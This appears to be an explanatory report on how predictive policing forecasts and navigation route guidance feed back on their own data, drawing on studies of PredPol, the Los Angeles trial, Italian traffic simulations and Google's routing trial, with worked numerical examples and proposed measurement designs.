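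The direction of the bias depended mainly on the data. PredPol's patrols shifted towards Black neighbourhoods when it was trained on aggravated assaults, and towards white neighbourhoods in most settings when it was trained on all crimes. Even with all crimes, Black neighbourhoods still received more police on average in most simulations. The bias also depended on the algorithm. With all crimes, the neighbourhoods that PredPol over-policed most often were mainly white, but those that the two density maps over-policed were mainly Black.

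These results show how the algorithms tend to behave, not what happened in Baltimore. The simulation treats the city's recorded crimes as all the crime there was, gives every neighbourhood the same reporting rate, and assumes that patrols deter nobody. It also has no run without feedback for comparison, so seasonal changes in real crime may explain some of the changes in the results.

Semsar and colleagues describe an earlier study by Chapman and others that tested PredPol's model on synthetic crimes scattered at random. Hot spots formed within 48 simulated days, but none appeared when the researchers removed the feedback. Semsar and colleagues note that the simulated police visited only the ten highest-ranked areas, so the limit on patrols could have produced the hot spots whichever model ranked the areas.

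### The Los Angeles trial

A randomised field trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police compared PredPol's algorithm with a police analyst between November 2011 and January 2013. Every day, each marked 20 boxes on a map. The researchers chose one of the two maps at random, and officers patrolled its boxes when they had time, without knowing whether the algorithm or the analyst had made it. The algorithm learned from burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars, which victims usually report themselves.

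*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) compared arrests on 249 days when police used the algorithm's map with arrests on 261 days when they used the analyst's. The proportions of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly across the divisions (p = 0.70) or inside the boxes (p = 0.40). Total arrests were also similar, but many more took place inside the algorithm's boxes than inside the analyst's. North Hollywood's figures are adjusted for its smaller number of algorithm days.

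| Division | Arrests in boxes, analyst's map | Arrests in boxes, algorithm's map | Arrests per recorded crime in boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 33 of 1,016 | 61 of 1,092 | 14.9% and 8.5% |
| North Hollywood | 34 of 1,614 | 57 of 1,531 | 7.0% and 5.6% |
| Southwest | 102 of 2,840 | 208 of 2,702 | 10.3% and 10.7% |

Brantingham and colleagues attribute the extra arrests to the higher crime rate in the algorithm's boxes, since arrests per recorded crime did not rise significantly. This is plausible, but patrols might also inflate recorded crime. Both maps existed every day, so a better check would be to count the arrests and crimes in the algorithm's boxes on days when officers had the analyst's map.

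Isaac criticised the study for counting arrests of every kind when the algorithm targeted only property crimes. He also converted the arrests into rates per resident and found a significant increase for Black people inside the boxes. This result is weak. In Foothill, for example, it rests on an increase from two arrests to nine, and expressing these as rates per 100,000 residents makes the numbers larger without adding evidence.

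The trial could not show what happens in the long run. It switched between maps from day to day, so crimes discovered using one map could enter the records used to produce the other, and any slow build-up would affect both. It compared two ways of directing patrols but had no comparison group without directed patrols. It also lasted less than eight months in each division and did not measure whether records became more concentrated over time. Brantingham, who co-founded PredPol, and his colleagues warn that the result may not hold for systems that learn from arrests or from offences that police can choose whether to pursue.

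### Boxes that officers never saw

*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) reports the check that was missing in Los Angeles, made in another large American jurisdiction. On 20 November 2019, the police there changed PredPol's settings to add two kinds of burglary to the crimes used for daytime forecasts. PredPol kept calculating the old boxes in the background but stopped sending them to officers, so Jabri could compare boxes that officers had received with similar boxes that they never saw.

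In the boxes given to officers, serious property and violent crime was lower by about 3 crimes per 1,000 boxes per shift, or roughly 30 per cent. The crime did not seem to move to neighbouring boxes, because the total for each box and its eight neighbours also fell. Recorded traffic incidents rose, although this result was only marginally significant. Calls about gunshots also rose, perhaps because residents were more willing to call with police nearby or because officers heard the shots themselves.

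Patrols thus seem to have reduced some crimes and increased the recording of others in the same places. A forecast that sends a patrol may be self-defeating for burglary, because the patrol prevents the crime, and self-fulfilling for traffic offences, because the patrol finds them. A single study without data on where officers went can't establish the size of either effect. Other trials have found less deterrence. R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* reports that a randomised evaluation in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no meaningful drop in property crime.

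### Comparing the record with a victim survey

Recorded crime is the amount of crime multiplied by the share that gets recorded. To find out which of the two has changed, an analyst needs a measure of crime that doesn't depend on patrols, such as a survey asking residents whether they have been victims. In the next table, districts A and B start with 100 crimes each, and patrols then move from B to A.

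| | Crimes according to a survey (A, B) | Share recorded (A, B) | Recorded crimes (A, B) | A's share of the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100, 100 | 50%, 50% | 50, 50 | 50% |
| Only recording changes | 100, 100 | 58%, 42% | 58, 42 | 58% |
| Only crime changes | 116, 84 | 50%, 50% | 58, 42 | 58% |
| Recording changes and patrols deter 30% of crime in A | 70, 100 | 58%, 42% | 41, 42 | 49% |

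The second and third rows have identical records, and only the survey distinguishes them. In the last row, two large effects cancel out, so the record has hardly changed and a drift alarm would not go off. The ratio of recorded crimes in A to those in B is 0.97, but the ratio of actual crimes is 0.70 according to the survey. Uneven recording has therefore inflated A's record relative to B's by a factor of 0.97/0.70, or about 1.4.

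Surveys of this kind are expensive. Suppose 5 per cent of households in one district and 6 per cent in another were burgled last year. A survey would need about 8,200 households in each district to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference. A city could afford this for a few large districts, but not for thousands of boxes. *Surveying Residential Burglaries* (2012) notes that police counts are typically the only crime data collected systematically at the local level.

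### Bias in reports and emergency calls

Emergency call data are cheaper to collect and cover the whole city, but they depend on whether people choose to call. Isaac cites American survey data in which victims reported only 40 per cent of non-lethal violent incidents and 32 per cent of property crimes. According to Semsar and colleagues, Akpinar and others found in a simulation of Bogotá that even an algorithm trained only on victims' reports predicted fewer hot spots than the crime warranted in districts where victims reported less.

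An analyst can still measure changes in crime over time if the reporting gap stays constant, but not if patrols change people's willingness to call the police. Isaac cites a study of 26 large American cities in which 10 per cent more officers were associated with a 1.54 per cent higher reporting rate for household thefts. If the same relation held within a city, doubling the patrols in a district would raise its reports of household theft by about 11 per cent with no change in crime. Policing can also reduce reporting. Another study estimated that minority neighbourhoods in Milwaukee made 22,200 fewer emergency calls after police officers beat Frank Jude.

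Researchers have ways to look for differences between the crimes that occur and those that are reported. *A Path-Dependent Agent-Based Microsimulation of Crime and Violence Reduction Policy Portfolios* (2026) models Bolivia and tracks victimisation and reporting separately, so a reform that increases trust can raise reports without raising crime. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) compares each area's reporting profile with those of similar areas. An unusual profile is a reason to investigate but does not establish that crimes are missing from the record.

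### Randomising some patrols

A department can get better evidence by sending some patrols to boxes chosen at random, including places the forecast would neglect. The crimes these patrols discover per hour show how crime is distributed without the forecast's influence on where officers look. Officers should not know which boxes came from the forecast, because they may be more alert where they expect crime. The Los Angeles trial showed that this concealment is practical.

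The department can also withhold a random half of the forecast boxes from officers, as Jabri's jurisdiction accidentally did with its old boxes. If patrols deter crime, victims should report fewer crimes in the boxes officers receive than in the withheld ones. If patrols mainly record more crime, officers should discover more crimes in the boxes they receive, while victims report about as many in both groups.

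At the crime rates Jabri observed, an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 30 per cent fall in serious crime would require about 16,000 boxes in each group, counting each box once per shift. A city with ten districts and 24 boxes in each would need more than four months. If her estimate of deterrence is right, about 46 serious crimes that patrols could have prevented would happen in the withheld boxes, though the same officers might prevent some crimes elsewhere.

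This experiment measures the immediate effects of a patrol. To test whether the record narrows over several years, the department would have to assign whole districts to either forecast-led or independent patrols. It would also have to train a separate model on each group's records to avoid interference between the groups.

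## Route guidance and the concentration of traffic

A forecast of a clear road can draw so many drivers there that it turns out wrong, whereas a crime forecast can lead to police records that match it. But navigation services give advice every day, and as drivers and services adjust to the results, traffic can settle into a steady pattern that is easy to forecast. Route guidance can therefore raise or lower a service's forecasting error, depending on how old the service's information is and how many drivers follow its advice.

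### Two roads and delayed advice

Suppose 1,000 drivers set out every hour for the same town and can take road A or road B. Each road takes 10 + n/50 minutes when n drivers use it, so both take 20 minutes if the drivers split evenly. A navigation service reports the previous hour's times, and everyone takes whichever road was quicker. In the first hour, 520 drivers happen to choose A.

| Hour | Times the service reports (A, B) | Drivers (A, B) | Actual times (A, B) |
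|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None yet | 520, 480 | 20.4, 19.6 |
| 2 | 20.4, 19.6 | 0, 1,000 | 10, 30 |
| 3 | 10, 30 | 1,000, 0 | 30, 10 |
| 4 | 30, 10 | 0, 1,000 | 10, 30 |

From the third hour on, every driver expects a 10-minute journey but has a 30-minute one. Although the time on each road swings by 20 minutes from hour to hour, an analyst who looked only at drivers' journey times would find no spread, because all the journeys are equally long.

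Real drivers respond less sharply. Suppose that for each minute by which one road's reported time is longer, k drivers move to the other. If A has 500 + d drivers, it is d/25 minutes slower than B, so an hour later it has 500 − kd/25. The imbalance changes sides every hour and is multiplied by k/25. If k is 20, the swings shrink by a fifth each hour, and if k is 30, they grow by a fifth. Reporting the average of the last two hours would make the swings die out for any k below 50.

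The service could also anticipate how drivers will respond. Suppose an accident adds four minutes to road A. If the service sends 400 drivers to A and 600 to B, both roads take 22 minutes, and a forecast of 22 minutes is correct for everyone. To do this, the service has to give different drivers different advice, because a single recommendation would send them all the same way.

Krall, Burg and colleagues (2021), in *Obscuring digital route choice information prevents delay-induced congestion*, analysed a more realistic pair of roads, where cars arrive continuously and travel times rise steeply as a road fills. With traffic at about 85 per cent of the roads' capacity, swings died out if the information was delayed by less than a critical amount. With longer delays, they grew until both roads jammed. They calculated that the critical delay at this level of traffic was about 5.5 times the time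 needed to drive the empty road. Live traffic data are rarely that old for a short road, but the delay also includes the time a driver takes to reach the road after choosing it.

Averaging helped when the information was old, but it made jams more likely when the information was nearly current, because averaging adds delay. Withholding the information from some drivers also prevented jams.

In *Effects of Prediction Feedback in Multi-Route Intelligent Traffic Systems*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2009) simulated three routes with a sign at the entrance that half the drivers obeyed. Signs showing recent travel times, speeds or congestion caused swings in traffic. A sign showing predicted congestion removed most of these swings and let the most cars through, but it produced the lowest average speed because the routes held nearly four times as many cars. The method stopped being useful when the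 system had to predict congestion about one journey time ahead.

### Concentration and overreaction

Transport researchers described these problems before most drivers had such advice. *Dynamic network models and driver information systems* (Ben-Akiva, de Palma and Kaysi, 1991) argues that better information for drivers could be counter-productive as well as beneficial, and extends a traffic model to include how drivers acquire and use it. Kaysi's doctoral thesis, *Framework and Models for the Provision of Real-Time Driver Information* (1992), which Ben-Akiva supervised, defines two of the harmful effects.

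Overreaction occurs when so many drivers respond to traffic information that they move the congestion to another road, sometimes back and forth, as in the table above. Kaysi's examples include a French radio service that advised holidaymakers when to leave and a 1979 simulation in which traffic swung between routes when 90 per cent of drivers received guidance.

Traffic concentrates because information makes drivers' beliefs more alike. Uninformed drivers misjudge travel times in different ways and so spread out over several routes and departure times, but once informed, those with the same preferences tend to choose the same route at the same time. Kaysi cites a model by Arnott and others in which perfect information could leave drivers worse off on average than no information.

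Overreaction happens when a guidance system fails to predict how drivers will use its information, so better forecasting can prevent it. Kaysi therefore wanted guidance systems to predict traffic from current conditions, the advice itself and drivers' likely response to it. BGR's *The 4 Best New Features Added To Google Maps In 2026* (2026) describes how Google Maps is moving from current traffic towards predicted traffic, which draws on historic trends. Such predictions can make advice less out of date, but they prevent overreaction only if they also account for the drivers who will follow the new advice. Concentration can happen even when the information is correct and every driver acts rationally.

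### More even journeys on fewer roads

Concentrating traffic on one route can make travel times more equal while reducing the variety of routes drivers take. Suppose 1,000 drivers can take a wide main road, which always takes 30 minutes, or a short cut, which takes 10 + n/50 minutes with n drivers on it. Drivers without a navigation app know only the main road. The app sends its users down the short cut as long as it is no slower than the main road. When half the drivers use the app, their trips take 20 minutes and the others' take 30, but when all of them use it, everyone takes the short cut and every trip takes 30 minutes.

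| Drivers with the app | Time on the short cut | Average journey | Standard deviation of journey times | Entropy of routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12 min | 28.2 min | 5.4 min | 0.47 bits |
| 50% | 20 min | 25.0 min | 5.0 min | 1 bit |
| 90% | 28 min | 28.2 min | 0.6 min | 0.47 bits |
| 100% | 30 min | 30.0 min | 0 min | 0 bits |

Journey times become more even with each row. The variety of routes increases until half the drivers have the app, then falls. Monitoring only one kind of spread would therefore be a misleading guide to the other. The average journey is shortest at 50 per cent adoption. At full adoption, the forecast of 30 minutes is correct and nobody can save time by switching routes, but drivers are no better off than if the short cut did not exist.

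A service that knew which road each driver was on could forecast every journey exactly in all four rows, so the loss of spread would not improve its score. *Impact on Traffic of Route Recommendations* (Toso, Frasca and Kibangou, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion about efficiency with a model of traffic flow. Real-time recommendations could produce stable traffic but could also make the road network less efficient when many drivers followed them.

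### Florence, Milan and Rome

In *The Traffic Concentration Effects of Urban Navigation Services*, Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens on real street maps. They used GPS records from private vehicles to estimate how many people drive between each pair of districts during the morning peak. They then requested routes for these trips from Bing Maps, Google Maps, Mapbox and three versions of TomTom, and ran the trips through a traffic simulator.

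The researchers varied the share of drivers following the recommendations from zero to 100 per cent in steps of ten percentage points. The other drivers took roughly the fastest route, because their estimates of the travel time on each road segment contained random errors. The researchers ran each setting ten times, with different drivers following the advice each time. They defined route diversity as the number of road segments that at least one vehicle used. The table gives their results for heavy traffic.

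| | Florence | Milan | Rome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in route diversity at full adoption | 11.8–14.3% | 3.8–6.9% | 9.7–14.3% |
| Adoption rate with the lowest CO₂ emissions | 70–80% | 60–100% | 20–70% |
| Share of emissions on the largest roads, from no adoption to full adoption | 17.6% to 36.3% | 9.9% to 26.4% | 26.0% to 33.7% |

As in the short-cut example, route diversity rose at low adoption, by about 1 per cent at most, then began to fall once adoption passed a threshold of between 25 and 50 per cent, depending on the city and service. Emissions per vehicle fell at first. In Rome, four of the six services eventually raised emissions above the level without guidance, by between 0.5 and 9.1 per cent, but in Milan, Google Maps and the three TomTom services still cut emissions by 19 to 22 per cent at full adoption. TomTom's eco-routing, which takes fuel use into account, followed the same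 general pattern as the others.

Cornacchia and colleagues attribute the concentration of traffic to navigation services giving similar answers to similar requests. Competition between providers is unlikely to prevent it, because their routes overlapped by 76 per cent on average. In an artificial grid city where everyone made the same trip, emissions kept falling even as routes became less varied. When the researchers added a second stream of traffic that crossed the first, the emissions savings levelled off. Having fewer routes brought more cars together at the same junctions, but did not by itself raise emissions.

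The size of these effects depends on how much drivers' routes would vary without an app, which the researchers had to assume. Their results were consistent with both smaller and larger random errors. Their measure of diversity counts a street that one car uses the same as one that thousands use, but the figures for the largest roads also show concentration.

The simulation does not show that traffic became easier to forecast, because it did not measure arrival-time errors or day-to-day variation. The services also gave routes for typical traffic, so their advice did not change in response to the jams it caused. Cornacchia and colleagues expect such feedback to make concentration worse, but live advice could also steer drivers away from a jammed road if it did not make them overreact.

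### Google's trial in ten American cities

Google has since tested whether it can spread traffic out. *The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) describes a six-month trial in which Google Maps alternated daily between its usual routing and a modified version in ten large American cities. The modified version steered drivers away from about 100 congested road segments in each city when another route took a similar time. It changed the recommendations for fewer than 2 per cent of trips.

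Speeds rose by about 2 per cent on the targeted segments, which saves 12 seconds on a ten-minute stretch, and by about 0.35 per cent across all the roads that gained or lost traffic. In Atlanta, traffic moved from a central highway to a larger number of roads, each of which gained fewer cars. The whole city switched at once, so interference between drivers with and without modified routes did not distort the comparison.

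The trial is better evidence about real drivers than a simulation, and it shows that a provider can use guidance to reduce concentration. It does not show what ordinary guidance does, because drivers also had navigation on the comparison days. Arora and Kreidieh work for Google. They report effects on speed, fuel and emissions, but not whether travel times became steadier.

An earlier simulation by Google researchers did compare navigation with drivers' original routes. In *Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps*, Arora, Li and colleagues (2021) estimated that users in Salt Lake City saved 6.5 per cent of their travel time and 1.7 per cent of their CO₂ emissions. Traffic was light because of the pandemic, and they expected larger savings as traffic recovered. The Italian simulations suggest that whether savings grow with traffic depends on the city. For most services in Milan,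 savings at full adoption were larger in heavy traffic than in light traffic, but in Rome heavy traffic and high adoption could turn savings into losses.

### Road sensors the provider does not own

A city can learn more by taking its own traffic measurements. *Introducing Mobility AI* (Arora and Kuznetsov, 2025) describes Google tools that help transport agencies measure and monitor traffic. These may be useful for planning, but a city that used them to assess Google's route guidance would depend on Google for the evidence. Data from users' phones would also miss other drivers, and the mix of users would change as more people adopted the app.

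Detectors in the road can count all vehicles, and cameras that match number plates at two points can measure how long each vehicle takes between them. For a fixed set of roads and hours, the city should record

- the number of vehicles on each road, to calculate how concentrated traffic is,
- travel times, to calculate how much they vary from day to day at the same hour, and
- the service's forecasts for a fixed list of trips, requested at the same times each day and saved before the outcome is known.

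The city also needs records of weather, roadworks and total traffic, which can change travel times without any help from an app.

Millions of vehicle records can still contain little evidence about how much traffic varies from day to day, because cars on the same road on the same morning share the same jams. Each morning is therefore roughly one observation. If the data follow a bell curve, an observed 10 per cent fall in variance is significant only with 1,400 mornings per period, which is more than five years of working days. A 30 per cent fall needs only about 120 mornings per period. Measuring more roads adds less evidence than the number of roads suggests, because neighbouring roads tend to jam at the same time.

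To test whether the service caused a change, the city can compare areas where adoption grew at different rates. Suppose the variance of travel times fell by 20 per cent in an area where adoption doubled and by 8 per cent in one where it stayed the same. Relative to the second area, variance in the first fell by about 13 per cent (0.80/0.92 ≈ 0.87). This is only suggestive, since people may adopt the service because their traffic is changing, and drivers from one area use roads in the other.

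### False closures and outages

Mistakes by the service can provide better evidence, because they change the advice for reasons unrelated to traffic. On 29 May 2025, Google Maps wrongly showed major roads across Germany as closed. According to TechSpot's *German roads thrown into chaos after Google Maps mislabels highways as closed* (2025), many users switched to smaller roads, which then jammed. For more than half a day on 10 March 2026, Google Maps wrongly showed part of the southbound A3 motorway near Wiesbaden as closed. According to the City of Wiesbaden's press release *False Report Circulated for Hours*, many drivers left the motorway, and the effects on city traffic were particularly severe during the rush hour.

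Analysts could use sensor counts from such an incident to estimate the service's influence. If a motorway usually carries 3,000 cars an hour and carried only 2,400 during a false closure, about a fifth of drivers diverted. This probably overstates the response to ordinary advice, because "closed" is a much stronger message than "two minutes slower". The 2025 incident also happened at the start of a holiday weekend, when roads might have jammed anyway, so analysts would need to compare the affected roads with others that day and with the same holiday in earlier years.

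An outage shows what happens when drivers get less advice. Google (2026) published a log of a fault on 11 March 2026 that affected its routing services for software developers for more than four hours. A city could compare the times in the log with its sensor records, but it would first have to check whether the fault affected the apps that drivers use. Android Authority (2026) reported a different fault in July 2026, which removed the coloured traffic lines from Google Maps while route calculations kept working. If traffic patterns stayed the same during that fault, drivers were probably responding more to recommended routes than to the colours on the map.

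Planned changes can be repeated, so they give stronger evidence than short faults, which show only quick responses. If Google told a city on which days its trial used the modified routing, the city could use its own sensors to check the speed gains and compare the variance of travel times on days with and without the change.

### Splitting the arrival-time error

A navigation service's arrival-time error can fall because its forecasts improve, because traffic becomes steadier, or because the service sends more people along roads that were always easy to forecast. The third explanation is plausible because guidance moved traffic onto the largest roads in the Italian simulations.

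In the next example, errors are in squared minutes. The provider ran its new model on stored records of the old traffic, so the first two rows differ only in the model.

| | Error on motorways | Error on city streets | Trips on motorways | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, old traffic | 9 | 49 | 50% | 29.0 |
| New model, old traffic | 8 | 44 | 50% | 26.0 |
| New model, old traffic, new mix of roads | 8 | 44 | 80% | 15.2 |
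| New model, new traffic | 6 | 34 | 80% | 11.6 |

The average error has fallen by 17.4. Better forecasting accounts for 3.0 of this and steadier traffic on each kind of road for 3.6. The other 10.8 comes from moving trips to motorways.

A city usually cannot run the provider's model on old traffic, but it can track the error of a simple baseline, such as the average travel time for each road, weekday and hour. If the baseline's error falls on the same roads, traffic there has become steadier. If only the service's error falls, its forecasting has probably improved. When traffic has become steadier, the comparisons between areas and the natural experiments can help show whether the service caused the change.

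### Who gains from steadier traffic

A city may want steadier traffic even if the average journey time stays the same. Suppose journey times follow a bell curve with an average of 30 minutes and a standard deviation of 10. To arrive on time on 95 per cent of days, a driver has to allow 46 minutes. If the standard deviation falls to 5 minutes, 38 minutes is enough. Kaysi cites a 1991 study by Koutsopoulos and Yablonski of route guidance after accidents. The few drivers who received guidance saved little time on average, but the standard deviation of their travel times fell by up to 80 per cent.

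Concentrated traffic may harm people who live along the recommended routes. An extra 200 cars an hour hardly changes a main road that carries 2,000, but a residential street that carries 50 would have five times as much traffic. *Integrating ethical, societal and environmental issues into algorithm design courses* (2025) notes that apps sometimes send long-distance drivers through residential areas to save a negligible amount of time. It lists noise, pollution, danger near schools and blocked access to hospitals among the harms. Measures of drivers' travel times or forecast errors don't include these harms.

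Keeping traffic on main roads still has drawbacks. In the Italian simulations, the largest roads made up only about 6 per cent of the network but accounted for a growing share of the emissions. Cornacchia and colleagues point out that the neighbourhoods beside these roads are often on the edge of the city, and that more traffic there could worsen existing inequalities.

A city should therefore measure traffic, noise and air quality on the streets that gain cars, as well as how steady journeys are. It could also ask providers to send fewer cars down particular streets. In its trial, Google raised the penalty that its routing algorithm assigned to congested segments, and a provider could do the same for streets near schools and hospitals. This would lengthen some drivers' journeys and move some of the traffic to other people's streets.
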